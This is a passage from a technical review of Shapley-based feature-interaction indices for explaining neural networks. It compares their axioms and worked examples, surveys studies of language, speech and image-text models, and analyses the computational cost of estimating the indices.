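where the sum runs over every set R that contains S and has more than k members. Faith-Shap gives up the recursive axiom and interaction distribution, the fifth axiom of the STI. Its own fifth condition is that the scores must come from a regression. Tsai and colleagues consider this more natural than the other two. It is still an extra assumption, and someone who doesn't intend to predict v(T) from the scores has no particular reason to accept it.

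### The same derivatives, weighted differently

For pairs at k = 2, these indices are all weighted averages of Δ_S v(T). The table gives the weight of a single coalition T of size t, and the share of m(R) that goes to each pair inside a set R of r features. Thies and colleagues tabulate both kinds of weight for the SII and the Banzhaf index at every group size.

| Index | Weight of Δ_S v(T) for a pair | Pair's share of m(R) | Efficient across groups? | Distinctive condition |
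|---|---|---|---|---|
| STI | (2/n) / C(n − 1, t) | 2 / [r(r − 1)] | yes | interaction distribution |
| SII | 1 / [(n − 1) · C(n − 2, t)] | 1 / (r − 1) | no | recursive axiom |
| k-Shapley | same as SII | 1 / (r − 1) | yes | top order equals SII |
| Faith-Shap | 6 (t + 1)! (n − t − 1)! / (n + 1)! | 6 / [r(r + 1)] | yes | best weighted fit to v |
| Banzhaf | 1 / 2ⁿ⁻² | 1 / 2ʳ⁻² | no | 2-efficiency |

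The indices differ in how their diagonal integrals weight x, the probability that each other feature is present. The STI's weight falls as x increases, the SII's is constant, Faith-Shap's is 6x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/2, and the Banzhaf index puts all of its weight at x = 1/2.

In a 20-word sentence, the contexts for a pair contain about six other words on average under the STI and nine under all the other indices. Those other indices differ in how widely the context sizes spread around nine. The empty context has a weight of 1/19 under the SII and 1/262,144 under the Banzhaf index.

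### A four-way cross

For the three-way cross (r = 3), the SII, Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf index all give each pair 1/2, while the STI gives 1/3. To separate the first three, we can use four features that produce an output of 1 when all are present and 0 otherwise, with k = 2.

A pair here has a joint effect of 1 when both of the other features are present and 0 in every other context, so its score is the weight an index gives that one context. The STI gives contexts with zero, one and two other features total weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The SII gives them 1/3 each. Faith-Shap gives them 3/10, 2/5 and 3/10, and the Banzhaf index gives them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

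| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum over 4 features | Sum over 6 pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STI | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SII | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| k-Shapley | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −4/5 | 9/5 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 2 |

The three efficient indices reach the correct total of 1, but k-Shapley and Faith-Shap give single features negative scores, even though no feature in this model ever lowers the output. The negative scores make sense in a prediction formula, where they offset pair scores that would otherwise predict too much for the full input, but they are misleading as descriptions of what a feature does. The partnership rule explains the SII's 1/3, since merging a pair leaves a cross of three players, each with a Shapley value of 1/3.

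### The case against the SII

Dhamdhere and colleagues base their argument on the two functions they used to test the STI. One is the three-way cross, v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c · x₁x₂x₃. The SII gives each pair c/2, so the pairs total 3c/2, although the cross adds only c to the output. If the function is only a cross of n features that adds 1 to the output, the pair scores total n/2. The inflation depends on the number of features in the cross, which is generally unknown, so no fixed correction removes it.

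One can try to repair the total by subtracting half of each pair score from the Shapley values of its two members, as the k-Shapley values do at k = 2. Each feature in the three-way cross has a Shapley value of 1 + c/3 and belongs to two pairs, so its main effect becomes 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. The paper gives 1 − c/3, which cannot be right because three such terms plus the pair scores' total of 3c/2 come to 3 + c/2, and efficiency requires 3 + c. The main effect therefore turns negative when c exceeds 6, not 3 as the paper states. The objection to a negative main effect still holds, since each feature adds 1 on its own, but it applies equally to Faith-Shap, which also gives 1 − c/6.

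Faith-Shap limits the inflation for larger crosses. Its pair scores for a pure n-way cross add up to 3(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is always less than 3. With 20 features, the pairs total about 2.7 and the single features about −1.7, for a sum of 1. The k-Shapley values have the same sum, but their pairs total 10 and their single features −9.

The majority function equals 1 when at least half of the features are present, and 0 otherwise. With more than two features, the SII of every pair is zero. A pair is complementary when the other features present are two short of the threshold and redundant when they are one short, and the SII weights these cases equally, so they cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues find it implausible that a vote should involve no pairwise interaction. With three features, the SII of the whole triple is −2, which they also find hard to interpret. As features are added, the sum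 of the SII over all groups alternates in sign and grows without limit in magnitude, although the function never exceeds 1.

The zero is a weaker objection to the SII than the divergence, because opposite effects can cancel in any average, including the STI. The STI avoids zero here only because it puts more weight on the smaller coalition. Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf index also give zero to every pair whenever the number of features is odd. With four features, the indices differ even in sign. The STI of a pair is 1/6, the SII is 0, Faith-Shap gives −1/10 and the Banzhaf index gives −1/4. All four are correct averages of the same derivatives, so the example mainly shows that a single average gives little information about a threshold.

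### The case against the STI

Tsai and colleagues object to the STI because it scores small groups only in the empty context. Their main example has 11 people working on a task that needs at least two. A team of size q ≥ 2 produces

v = q − p · q(q − 1)/2,

and a team of one or none produces nothing. Each person brings 1 unit, and each pair loses p on average because its members may fail to cooperate. One would therefore expect scores near 1 for each person and near −p for each pair. These are the scores at k = 2. The k-Shapley row follows from the SII row by the rule above.

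| Index | Person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STI | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| SII | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| k-Shapley | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.19 |
| Banzhaf | 0.51 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.21 |

At p = 0.1, the STI indicates that people help each other, even though adding a colleague to any team of two or more makes each person less productive. At p = 0.2, the STI is zero for every person and every pair. The full team produces 11 − 11 = 0 and a lone worker also produces 0, so efficiency and symmetry leave nothing to distribute. Yet a team of five produces 3. The Faith-Shap scores for its five members and their ten pairs add up to a prediction of about 2.9, compared with 0 for the STI scores.

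Without the rule about lone workers, v would contain only single and pair effects, and the STI, k-Shapley and Faith-Shap would all give exactly 1 and −p. The rule changes v only for teams of one, but it raises every STI pair score by 0.2 and every SII pair score by 0.1. It raises Faith-Shap's pair scores by only 0.009, because Faith-Shap gives little weight to nearly empty contexts.

Raising k does not fix the STI's problem here. At k = 3 and p = 0.2, each person still scores 0, each pair scores 1.8 and each triple scores −0.6. The pair scores correctly describe the first two workers to arrive, who produce 1.8 together and nothing alone, but they give little information about how a team of eight performs.

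A second example in the same paper has increasing returns. Eleven members of a family can each run a wind turbine that earns 3 units, and the cost per turbine falls as they build more. The family already owns one turbine, so the first member pays nothing to build. The STI gives each member 3 and each pair −0.29, which would mean that members hinder each other. These values again result from a special case at size one, here the free turbine. Faith-Shap gives 1.20 and 0.07, and the positive pair value reflects the savings from building together.

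### The reply on behalf of the STI

Dhamdhere and colleagues deliberately keep the effects of larger groups out of the lower orders, so a score of 0 for a single worker means that the worker produces nothing alone, which is true in the 11-player game. The Faith-Shap score of 0.95 describes an average over teams and is wrong for anyone working alone. For a sentiment network, it may matter a good deal whether "good" has an effect of its own or only contributes to larger phrases.

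The STI scores of groups smaller than k also stay the same as k grows. In the four-way cross, a pair's STI is 1/6 at k = 2 and 0 from k = 3 onwards. Its Faith-Shap score is 3/10 at k = 2, −1/5 at k = 3 and 0 at k = 4, so raising k for the same prediction would make the pair appear to go from cooperating to interfering to not interacting. The pair's k-Shapley value changes similarly, from 1/3 to −1/6 to 0.

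Fumagalli and colleagues consider this dependence on k a drawback of Faith-Shap because it makes explanations of different orders hard to relate. They also point out that nobody has found an expression for Faith-Shap's lower-order scores in terms of discrete derivatives. The SII's score for a group does not depend on k. Tsai and colleagues want the dependence because the best formula with pairs and the best formula with triples are different, so their pair terms need not agree. This defence is fair as long as readers treat the scores as one set and do not carry a single pair score from one explanation to another.

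### Which question each index answers

No interaction index is the most natural in general, because the extra axioms behind each one serve different purposes. The STI suits someone who wants to know what a small group does by itself, starting from an empty input, and is willing to read the scores for groups of size k as mixtures. A developer checking whether a network has learned negation could use the STI with k = 3, so that the pair scores are not mixtures.

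The SII measures how much one feature changes another's Shapley value. It works for ranking pairs, but its scores should not be added up. Readers who need a total can use the k-Shapley values instead. The Banzhaf index measures how two features interact when about half of the rest are present, and it suits cases where the division into features is arbitrary and may later change. Faith-Shap finds the short formula that best predicts the output as features are added and removed, so it is better for estimating what would happen if several words were deleted at once.

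When all 2ⁿ values of v are available, every index can be computed from them, so there is no need to choose just one. If the STI and Faith-Shap scores of a pair differ at k = 2, the model must contain effects of three or more features that involve that pair. Matching scores are weaker evidence that such effects are absent, because several of them can cancel.

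## What do interaction indices reveal about neural networks?

Researchers have used interaction indices to look for negation in sentiment networks, grammar in language models, and links between words and image regions in image–text models. The studies use different indices and remove features in different ways, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Most of the networks studied are far smaller than those in use today.

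### Negation and word matching

Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the STI on a convolutional network that rates film reviews. To remove a word, they set its embedding to zero. They computed the index for a hundred test sentences and picked out word pairs with large scores. The scores below are fractions of the total change in the output.

| Pattern | Phrase in the review | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
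| Negation | "won't be disappointed" | 0.778 |
| Intensification | "both inspiring" | 0.1 |
| Intensification at the start of a review | "A crisp" | 0.48 |
| Interaction opposite in sign to the single words | "excellent principal singers, a youthful and good-looking diva" | −0.224 |
| Praise in the third person | "make a terrific effort" | −0.545 |

The negation score is what one would hope for from a working sentiment network. The explanations for "A crisp" and "terrific" are less certain. Because "A" has almost no effect alone, Dhamdhere and colleagues think "crisp" has a stronger effect when it opens the review. They also think the network gives less weight to "terrific" because reviewers normally give their own opinions in the first person. Moving "A crisp" to the middle of a review, or rewriting the sentence containing "terrific" in the first person, would test these ideas, but they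 don't report doing so. Hand-picked examples also don't show how common each pattern is.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also studied QANet, a network that answers a question by marking a span of text in a paragraph. Earlier studies had examined whether such networks ignore important question words. Pairwise interaction scores also show which paragraph words the question words interact with. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacts with "percent" in the paragraph, and in another, "total touchdowns" interacts with the same phrase in the paragraph. The inputs for both text tasks were too long for an exact calculation, so the researchers first used Integrated Gradients to select a few influential words, then computed the STI among those.

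### Syntax, idioms and speech sounds

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, averaged interactions over many sentences instead of picking examples. They compared BERT, a language model that fills in a hidden token using the words on both sides, with GPT-2, which predicts the next token from the preceding ones. They used Wikipedia text in pieces of at most 20 tokens and estimated the interactions from random orderings.

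A language model outputs one number for every word in its vocabulary, so Singhvi and colleagues computed a joint effect for each output. They then divided the length of the resulting vector by the length of the output vector for the full input. Their measure is a variant of the STI. It is never negative, so it gives the strength of an interaction but not its direction, and unlike STI scores, its scores don't add up to the change in the output.

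In both GPT-2 and BERT, tokens interact less the further apart they are, and less the further they are from the predicted token. To separate grammar from distance, Singhvi and colleagues compared only pairs with matching distances, then correlated the interaction scores with syntactic distance, the number of links between two words in a parse of the sentence. For GPT-2 the significant correlations ran from −0.05 to −0.09, so grammatically close words interact slightly more. For BERT they ran from −0.09 to 0.04. The GPT-2 correlation is consistent but tiny, although Singhvi and colleagues call it strong. A rank correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks.

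It also reverses the result of an earlier preprint from the same project, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), which found a stronger link to syntax in BERT than in GPT-2. The preprint used pieces of up to 50 tokens, which may or may not explain the change. Until that is resolved, I would not put much weight on either result.

The evidence on idioms is better because it includes a control. Singhvi and colleagues distinguished idioms such as "close call" from set phrases such as "near miss", whose words keep their ordinary meanings. In the 2025 version of their paper, pairs inside either kind of phrase interact more than average pairs in both models, and pairs inside idioms interact most. Words in set phrases also occur together often, so frequent co-occurrence alone does not explain why pairs inside idioms interact more than pairs inside set phrases.

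A low score is harder to interpret, because tokens that clearly belong together can score low. In the 2024 preprint, pieces of the same word interacted less than other neighbouring tokens in English, German and Turkish. The suggested reason is that a model can guess a missing piece from the rest of the word, so removing it changes little.

For speech, the study used wav2vec 2.0 and about 20 minutes of recordings, replacing removed sound with silence. Interactions were stronger across boundaries between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants, consistent with the known effect of neighbouring consonants on how a vowel sounds. Consonants pronounced with a more open mouth, as vowels are, also tended to interact more with their neighbours, though [g] scored unusually high for a consonant that blocks the air completely.

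### Testing an explanation without the right answer

For most networks, nobody has a correct explanation to compare the scores with. Researchers can still test whether the scores predict the network's output on coalitions that the estimator has not used. The prediction for a coalition T is v(∅) plus the scores of all groups inside T, and the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ [v(T) − predicted v(T)]² / Σ [v(T) − mean of v]².

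R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean. In the three-word film sentence, the Shapley values of network A have an R² of 0.08 over the eight coalitions. The STI scores at k = 2 have an R² of 0.99, because they miss only the small three-way effect.

R² depends on which coalitions the test includes. If each of 1,000 features is kept with probability one half, nearly every test input keeps between 450 and 550 of them, so a high R² is weak evidence that the scores predict well when only three features are removed. R² also favours indices fitted to minimise squared error, such as Faith-Shap. An STI score can be a correct average of discrete derivatives and still predict poorly.

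Insertion and deletion curves test whether an explanation finds the features that matter most by adding or removing features in order of their estimated importance and recording the network's output at each step. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) extend this test to pair scores. For each coalition size, they find the coalitions with the highest and lowest predicted outputs, run the network on both, and add up the differences between the two outputs.

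In the film sentence, the lowest-scoring pair of words under the Shapley values is "not" and "very", which is wrong because Network A gives that pair 0.0. Under the STI, the lowest-scoring pair is correctly "not" and "good", at −0.5. The total difference is 1.8 for the Shapley values and 2.3 for the STI.

### Long prompts

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) explains language models on inputs with up to about 1,000 features. It describes v with Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient belongs to a group of features and is added or subtracted depending on whether an even or odd number of those features is present. These coefficients are not STI scores, but one can calculate other indices from them. SPEX and its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), use fewer model evaluations by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

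The tests ran DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews, and the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. For the question-answering tasks, v measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer after parts of the prompt were removed. Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random coalitions per input. SPEX performed about as well as the best interaction indices on short inputs, and on long ones it improved on single-feature methods by up to 20%. The STI was among the baselines, but the main plots show only the best performers, so they give little information about it.

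HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues calculated the fraction of labelled sentences in each interaction, averaged over each method's ten strongest interactions, and SPEX had the highest average. In one 128-sentence example, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

This is encouraging, but the labels record which sentences a person needs, which may differ from the ones Llama used. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the labels are a flat list, whereas SPEX outputs combinations. The labels can therefore confirm that a group contains relevant sentences, but not that Llama had to combine them.

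### Images and captions

The networks CLIP and SigLIP-2 rate how well a caption matches an image. To explain these ratings, Baniecki and colleagues developed FIxLIP, which uses a weighted version of the Banzhaf interaction index. FIxLIP keeps each word token or image patch with probability p, which is 1/2 in the ordinary Banzhaf index.

On 1,000 image–caption pairs, FIxLIP did better on insertion and deletion than the existing methods for CLIP. A second test used four images tiled into one, with a caption naming one or more of their objects. A good explanation should give a word positive interactions with its own image and negative ones with the others. The table shows the share of interaction strength that had the correct sign; random scores get 0.25.

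| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (single scores) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (word–patch pairs only) | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The single-score methods fail partly because the test requires matching patches to words, which one number per patch cannot do. XCLIP does best with four objects but poorly on insertion and deletion. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the poor results to its leaving out single effects and interactions within the text or within the image.

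FIxLIP also revealed a case where the model correctly gave an image and its caption a high rating, but for the wrong reason. The strongest interaction was between the token "doll" in the caption and an image patch showing the printed word "dollar".

### The choice of replacement

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested interaction indices on networks that had learned a known grammar. In one grammar, the valid strings are correctly nested round and square brackets. They trained a small recurrent network to tell valid strings from strings with one altered bracket, until it made no mistakes. Each bracket should then interact most strongly with its partner. They measured the partner's average rank among all of a bracket's interactions, from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest), where chance is about 0.5.

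They repeated the test on English sentences with RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, after training it to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Here the expected partner is the word's parent in a parse. These are the results for the STI:

| Replacement for a removed token | Brackets | English sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 0.583 | 0.741 |
| Padding token | – | 0.708 |
| Bracket of the other type | 0.999 | – |
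| Tokens drawn regardless of the remaining input | 0.952 | 0.658 |
| Tokens drawn to fit the remaining input | 0.991 | – |

On a network that makes no errors, the STI barely beats chance when the replacements are zero embeddings, but is almost perfect when they are brackets of the other type. The SII scores 0.555 and 1.000 in the same two cases, so the choice of replacement matters far more than the choice between these indices.

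A network could reach perfect accuracy without matching brackets, just by counting each type, because altering one bracket always upsets the balance between opening and closing brackets of some type. But a network that only counted would treat all closing brackets of one type alike, so it could not consistently rank the true partner first. The score of 0.999 is therefore evidence that this network does more than count.

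The advice to use realistic replacements is hard to follow in English, because swapping bracket types has no equivalent there and choosing words that fit the rest of a sentence requires another language model. Zero embeddings did best among the options tested on RoBERTa. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that success on a small artificial task may not transfer to a large language model. The English scores are also harder to judge, because nobody knows how much RoBERTa relies on the links in a parse.

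Images raise the same problem. The 2024 preprint replaced pixels with the average colour and found that pixels near an object's edge interact least with their neighbours. It suggests that an altered pixel there looks like a compression artefact. If so, the low scores reflect the replacement as much as how the network handles edges.

### Unusual inputs

A sentence with most of its words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output on it may be erratic. The STI is especially vulnerable to this problem because it relies heavily on small coalitions.

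FIxLIP lets the user set p, the probability of keeping each token. An explanation computed with p = 0.7, which keeps most tokens, is more faithful than one computed with p = 0.3 when up to half of the input is missing, and less faithful when more than half is missing. The higher setting suits a developer who cares about small edits to real captions, but it gives less information about a word's effect by itself.

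Another remedy is to remove larger units. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) applies FIxLIP to a medical image–text model that splits "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Removing "dle" alone leaves a meaningless fragment, so the paper uses a parser to group tokens into phrases, each of which is kept or removed as a whole.

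On 128 short captions, grouping raised the median adjusted R², which penalises explanations with many terms, above 0.7. It also raised the insertion and deletion score from 0.73 to 0.79, though the scores varied widely between captions. On captions of more than 30 words, single tokens scored slightly better on insertion and deletion. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the token scores reflected the model's scattered attention to background words. But if the model does respond to those words, hiding them makes the explanation simpler but less accurate.

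### Pre-selected features

Selecting features by their individual scores can discard interactions. In network A, "good" has a Shapley value of only 0.1, so a filter could easily drop it and remove the negation from the explanation. In an extreme case, two words each raise the output by 1 alone but leave it unchanged together. Both have a Shapley value of 0, although their interaction is −2. Integrated Gradients also gives one score per word, so the sentiment and QANet results may omit such pairs.

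The filter also changes v, because the discarded words must be either kept in or removed from every input. For example, keeping "very" in every input changes the joint effect of "not" and "good" from −1.2 to −1.5.

Large inputs make filtering hard to avoid. One version of CLIP has 196 image patches, and with a 30-token caption that makes 25,425 possible pairs. By default, FIxLIP keeps the 72 tokens with the largest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. It can also keep every token and score only the 5,880 word–patch pairs, but then it misses negation within the caption. Baniecki and colleagues report lower faithfulness on larger inputs, but this doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because larger inputs are harder to explain anyway.

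SPEX avoids the filter by searching among all groups, but it can fail when many interactions matter. A cleaner test of filtering would check whether a filter keeps the strongest pairs on inputs short enough to score exactly. Jumelet and Zuidema computed exact scores for English sentences of up to 14 tokens.

### From scores to mechanisms

Two networks with the same value function v have the same interaction scores, even if their internal computations differ. A non-zero joint effect means that the output is not the sum of the features' separate effects, but it doesn't show at which step the network combines them.

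An interaction index can be nonzero simply because the network converts its output into a probability. Suppose a network adds up evidence from separate words, then applies the logistic function to the total. Two words each add 2 to a total that starts at 0. The probability is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.98 with both, so the joint effect is about −0.28. The words look redundant, although the network processed them separately until the last step. Their joint effect on the total before conversion is zero.

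Singhvi and colleagues apply softmax, which converts a model's outputs into probabilities, before computing interaction scores, so some of the interactions they measure may come from softmax. Kang and colleagues avoid this for sentiment by using the model's output before it is converted into a probability.

One case study used interactions to explain an error by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. The prompt changes the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, then asks whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Scores for individual words attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle.

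That is plausible, but those four words also carry much of the question's meaning, so removing them may just change the question. One could replace the trolley and lever with less familiar objects and see whether the error rate falls. If it did, that would support memorisation much more strongly than the interaction score does.

Rymarski and colleagues turned a medical image upside down, which lowered the model's similarity rating from 0.46 to 0.31. The phrase "the right lobe" lost its importance, and printed numbers became the main contributor. They infer that the model relies on the standard orientation of medical images. A single image cannot establish that in general, but the inference is based on the model's response to a changed input as well as on the scores.

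## Why are model evaluations the main cost?

The three-word film sentence has only eight coalitions, which a network can evaluate almost instantly, but each additional word doubles the number of coalitions. The table shows how long an exact calculation would take if each evaluation takes 10 milliseconds and the evaluations run one after another.

| Features | Coalitions | Time for one input | Time for 1,000 inputs |
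|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours | 121 days |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 365 million years | 365 billion years |

The last column matters because every input has its own v. Faster hardware raises the limit only slightly, since a computer a thousand times as fast could handle about ten more features in the same time.

In practice, researchers evaluate every coalition only up to a limit of 16 to 25 features. *shapiq*, a software library for Shapley values and interactions (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), includes every value of v for test problems with up to 16 features. Thirty images, each cut into 16 patches, took almost two million evaluations in total, and the whole collection of test problems took about 240 hours of processor time. Thies and colleagues go up to 25 features, which requires 33.6 million coalitions per input.

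One evaluation can also take far more computation than one forward pass. For tabular data, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) averages the model's output over 50 background examples for every coalition. An exact calculation with 20 features would then take about 52 million forward passes. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) mentions applications that retrain the model for every coalition, or even repeat the search for its best training settings.

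### The cheap part of the Shapley-Taylor index

STI scores below order k need fewer model evaluations than those of order k. Each is a Möbius coefficient, which depends only on the subsets of its own group, so computing all of them requires only coalitions with fewer than k members. For k = 2, that means running the network once with every feature removed and once with each feature alone, which is n + 1 evaluations.

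| Features | k | Scores below order k | Evaluations for these | Scores of order k | Evaluations for these, if exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 21 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 3 | 210 | 211 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
| 60 | 2 | 60 | 61 | 1,770 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 60 | 3 | 1,830 | 1,831 | 34,220 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The scores below the top order take few model evaluations and have no sampling error, so an estimator can use its remaining evaluations on the top order. This isn't possible with the other efficient indices, because even their single-feature scores depend on large coalitions.

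One more evaluation, of the full input, gives the sum of the top-order scores. In the film sentence, the output changes by −0.7 in total and the single-word scores add up to 0.6, so the three pair scores must add up to −1.3. Finding this sum takes five evaluations instead of eight. It doesn't show how the −1.3 divides among the pairs, but an estimator can use it to correct its pair scores.

The number of top-order scores, C(n, k), grows much more slowly than the number of coalitions and doesn't affect how many evaluations an exact calculation needs. Calculating the score for a single pair already requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ coalitions. Every other pair uses the same outputs with different signs and weights, so 190 pairs need no more evaluations than one. When an estimator samples coalitions, each output is also relevant to every pair, although not every estimator uses it for all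 of them.

### Evaluation time and the estimator's own arithmetic

An estimator's running time has two parts:

total time = budget m × time per evaluation + overhead.

The overhead is everything the estimator does besides querying v, such as choosing coalitions, fitting regressions and computing scores from the results. Fumagalli and colleagues regard the evaluations as the main bottleneck, so they first compare estimators at equal budgets. They then check the effect of overhead by assuming each evaluation takes 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 second. For a budget of 10,000 evaluations, the evaluations alone would take 10 seconds, 100 seconds, 17 minutes or 2.8 hours, respectively.

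When each evaluation takes 1 second, plotting error against running time gives almost the same curves as plotting it against the budget. At 0.001 seconds, differences in overhead matter more, but the paper's own estimator, OddSHAP, still performs best. These experiments ran on a laptop and estimated Shapley values, not interactions.

OddSHAP's overhead grows faster than its evaluation time. It fits decision trees to the sampled outputs, uses them to select interactions, and then runs a regression on the selected terms. The number of terms grows in proportion to the number of model evaluations, so the regression time grows with the cube of that number. Doubling the number of evaluations doubles the evaluation time but makes the regression take about eight times as long. Above 10,000 evaluations, the regression accounts for nearly all of the overhead.

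Estimators that use earlier results to choose each coalition require more arithmetic. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) find in *ShapleyOG* that the overhead of their adaptive method takes up most of the running time when each evaluation takes 0.01 seconds. They conclude that evaluations typically take more time than the overhead once each lasts at least 0.1 seconds, which they give as an example of the time for one forward pass.

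Their timings support this for moderate budgets. At 0.1 seconds each, 1,024 evaluations take 102 seconds, while the overhead stays below a minute even with 111 features. At 8,192 evaluations, the overhead on the larger problems is about 15 minutes, roughly as long as the 14 minutes of evaluations. ShaplEIG, the earlier version of the method, is much slower. With 101 features and 2,048 evaluations, its overhead was 18 hours, while the evaluations would take less than four minutes at 0.1 seconds each. So much overhead may be acceptable when each evaluation retrains a model, but not when it is a forward pass.

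### When evaluations are not the bottleneck

If the model is very fast, such as a small decision tree, almost any estimator will spend more time on its own arithmetic than on querying the model. The same happens with many features and a high explanation order, because the estimator has more scores to compute.

Thies and colleagues timed methods for estimating the Shapley interaction index for pairs and triples of features, with assumed model evaluation times of 0 to 100 milliseconds. One of their methods fits a linear regression with a term for every group of up to k features, which takes time proportional to m · n²ᵏ. Doubling the number of features makes this 16 times as slow for pairs and 64 times as slow for triples.

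Their method also corrects a fitted model's scores by computing a separate weighted sum over all the samples for every group. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so with 10,000 samples the triples alone would take more than a trillion multiplications. On the image–text model CLIP, with 60 to 72 features, the method took about ten times as long with the correction as without it, so overhead can matter for neural networks too. The correction did not improve the explanations in that test.

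Even the STI scores below the top order, which need fewer model evaluations than the top-order scores, take a long time to compute for long inputs. With 1,000 features and k = 3, they require 500,501 evaluations, or 83 minutes at 10 milliseconds each.

### Batching and caching

A graphics processor can run many coalitions through a network at once. This batching shortens the wait but uses more memory, and it doesn't reduce the number of evaluations.

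Batching is harder to combine with adaptive methods, which need earlier outputs before they can choose new coalitions. ShaplEIG updates its settings after every evaluation. ShapleyOG updates its settings only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. Between updates, its choices do not depend on the new outputs, so in principle all of those evaluations could run as one batch.

CLIP allows a more effective trick because it encodes the image and the caption separately before comparing them. One can encode several partial images and several partial captions, then compare every image with every caption. In the tests by Thies and colleagues, 10,000 model calls gave about 2.6 million values of v for one version of CLIP. Many of these values share a partial image or caption, so they contain less information than 2.6 million independent samples would. The trick requires a model that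 encodes images and text separately, so it doesn't work for a network that mixes words and image patches from the first layer.

Caching stores the output for each coalition so that the estimator never computes it twice. This helps most with very small and very large coalitions. A 20-word sentence has only 20 one-word coalitions, which random orderings soon repeat, but 184,756 ten-word coalitions. Caching uses memory but doesn't reduce accuracy if v is deterministic. If v averages over randomly drawn replacements, each reuse of a stored value repeats the same random error.

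### Fewer features

Grouping treats several words, pixels or patches as one feature. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so going from 20 features to 10 cuts it from about a million to about a thousand. Muschalik and colleagues divide images into 9 or 16 patches, or into 14 superpixels, which are regions of similar neighbouring pixels.

The explanation then loses all interactions inside a group. If "not good" is a single feature, its score includes the effect of the negation but does not separate that effect from those of the two individual words. Filtering, which Dhamdhere and colleagues used for their text examples, also reduces the exponent, but it drops features and their interactions.

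### Exact algorithms for particular models

A decision tree has enough visible structure to make sampling unnecessary. An input reaches a given leaf only if all the features in some set R are present and all the features in another set L are absent. Each leaf is therefore a simple value function, and by linearity the scores of the whole tree are the sums of the scores of its leaves. Thies and colleagues derive the STI of a leaf with output c. For a group S of size k whose members all belong to R or L, the leaf contributes

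c · (−1)ᵘ · k · B(u + r − k + 1, l − u + k),

where r and l are the sizes of R and L, u is the number of members of S in L, and B is the beta function. If a leaf requires three features to be present and none to be absent, each pair gets c · 2 · B(2, 2) = c/3, as in the three-way cross.

For a decision tree, one pass over the leaves gives the exact score of a group of features without running the model. Groups whose features never appear on the same path score zero. This method doesn't apply to a neural network, but it does apply to a tree fitted to the network's outputs.

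Graph neural networks, which often predict the properties of molecules, allow another way to reduce the number of model evaluations. In each layer, an atom receives information only from its neighbours, so after two layers its output depends only on atoms up to two bonds away. If the network then adds up the atoms' outputs, atoms can have a joint effect only if they all lie within two bonds of the same atom. *GraphSHAP-IQ*, the algorithm in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), uses this to compute exact scores.

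A molecule of 35 atoms has 34 billion coalitions. If no neighbourhood has more than ten atoms, there are at most 35 × 1,024 = 35,840 subsets to consider. The saving shrinks with more layers or bonds, because the neighbourhoods grow. It disappears in a typical language model, where a token can receive information from far across the text within one layer.

One can also design a network to be easy to explain. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) describes a network that represents only the effects of single features and pairs of features. With n features, computing its exact Shapley values takes 2(n + 1) network runs per background example, or 42 for 20 features. The paper compares this with n! runs for other networks, but that overstates the gain because different orderings of the features share coalitions, so 2ⁿ runs are enough.

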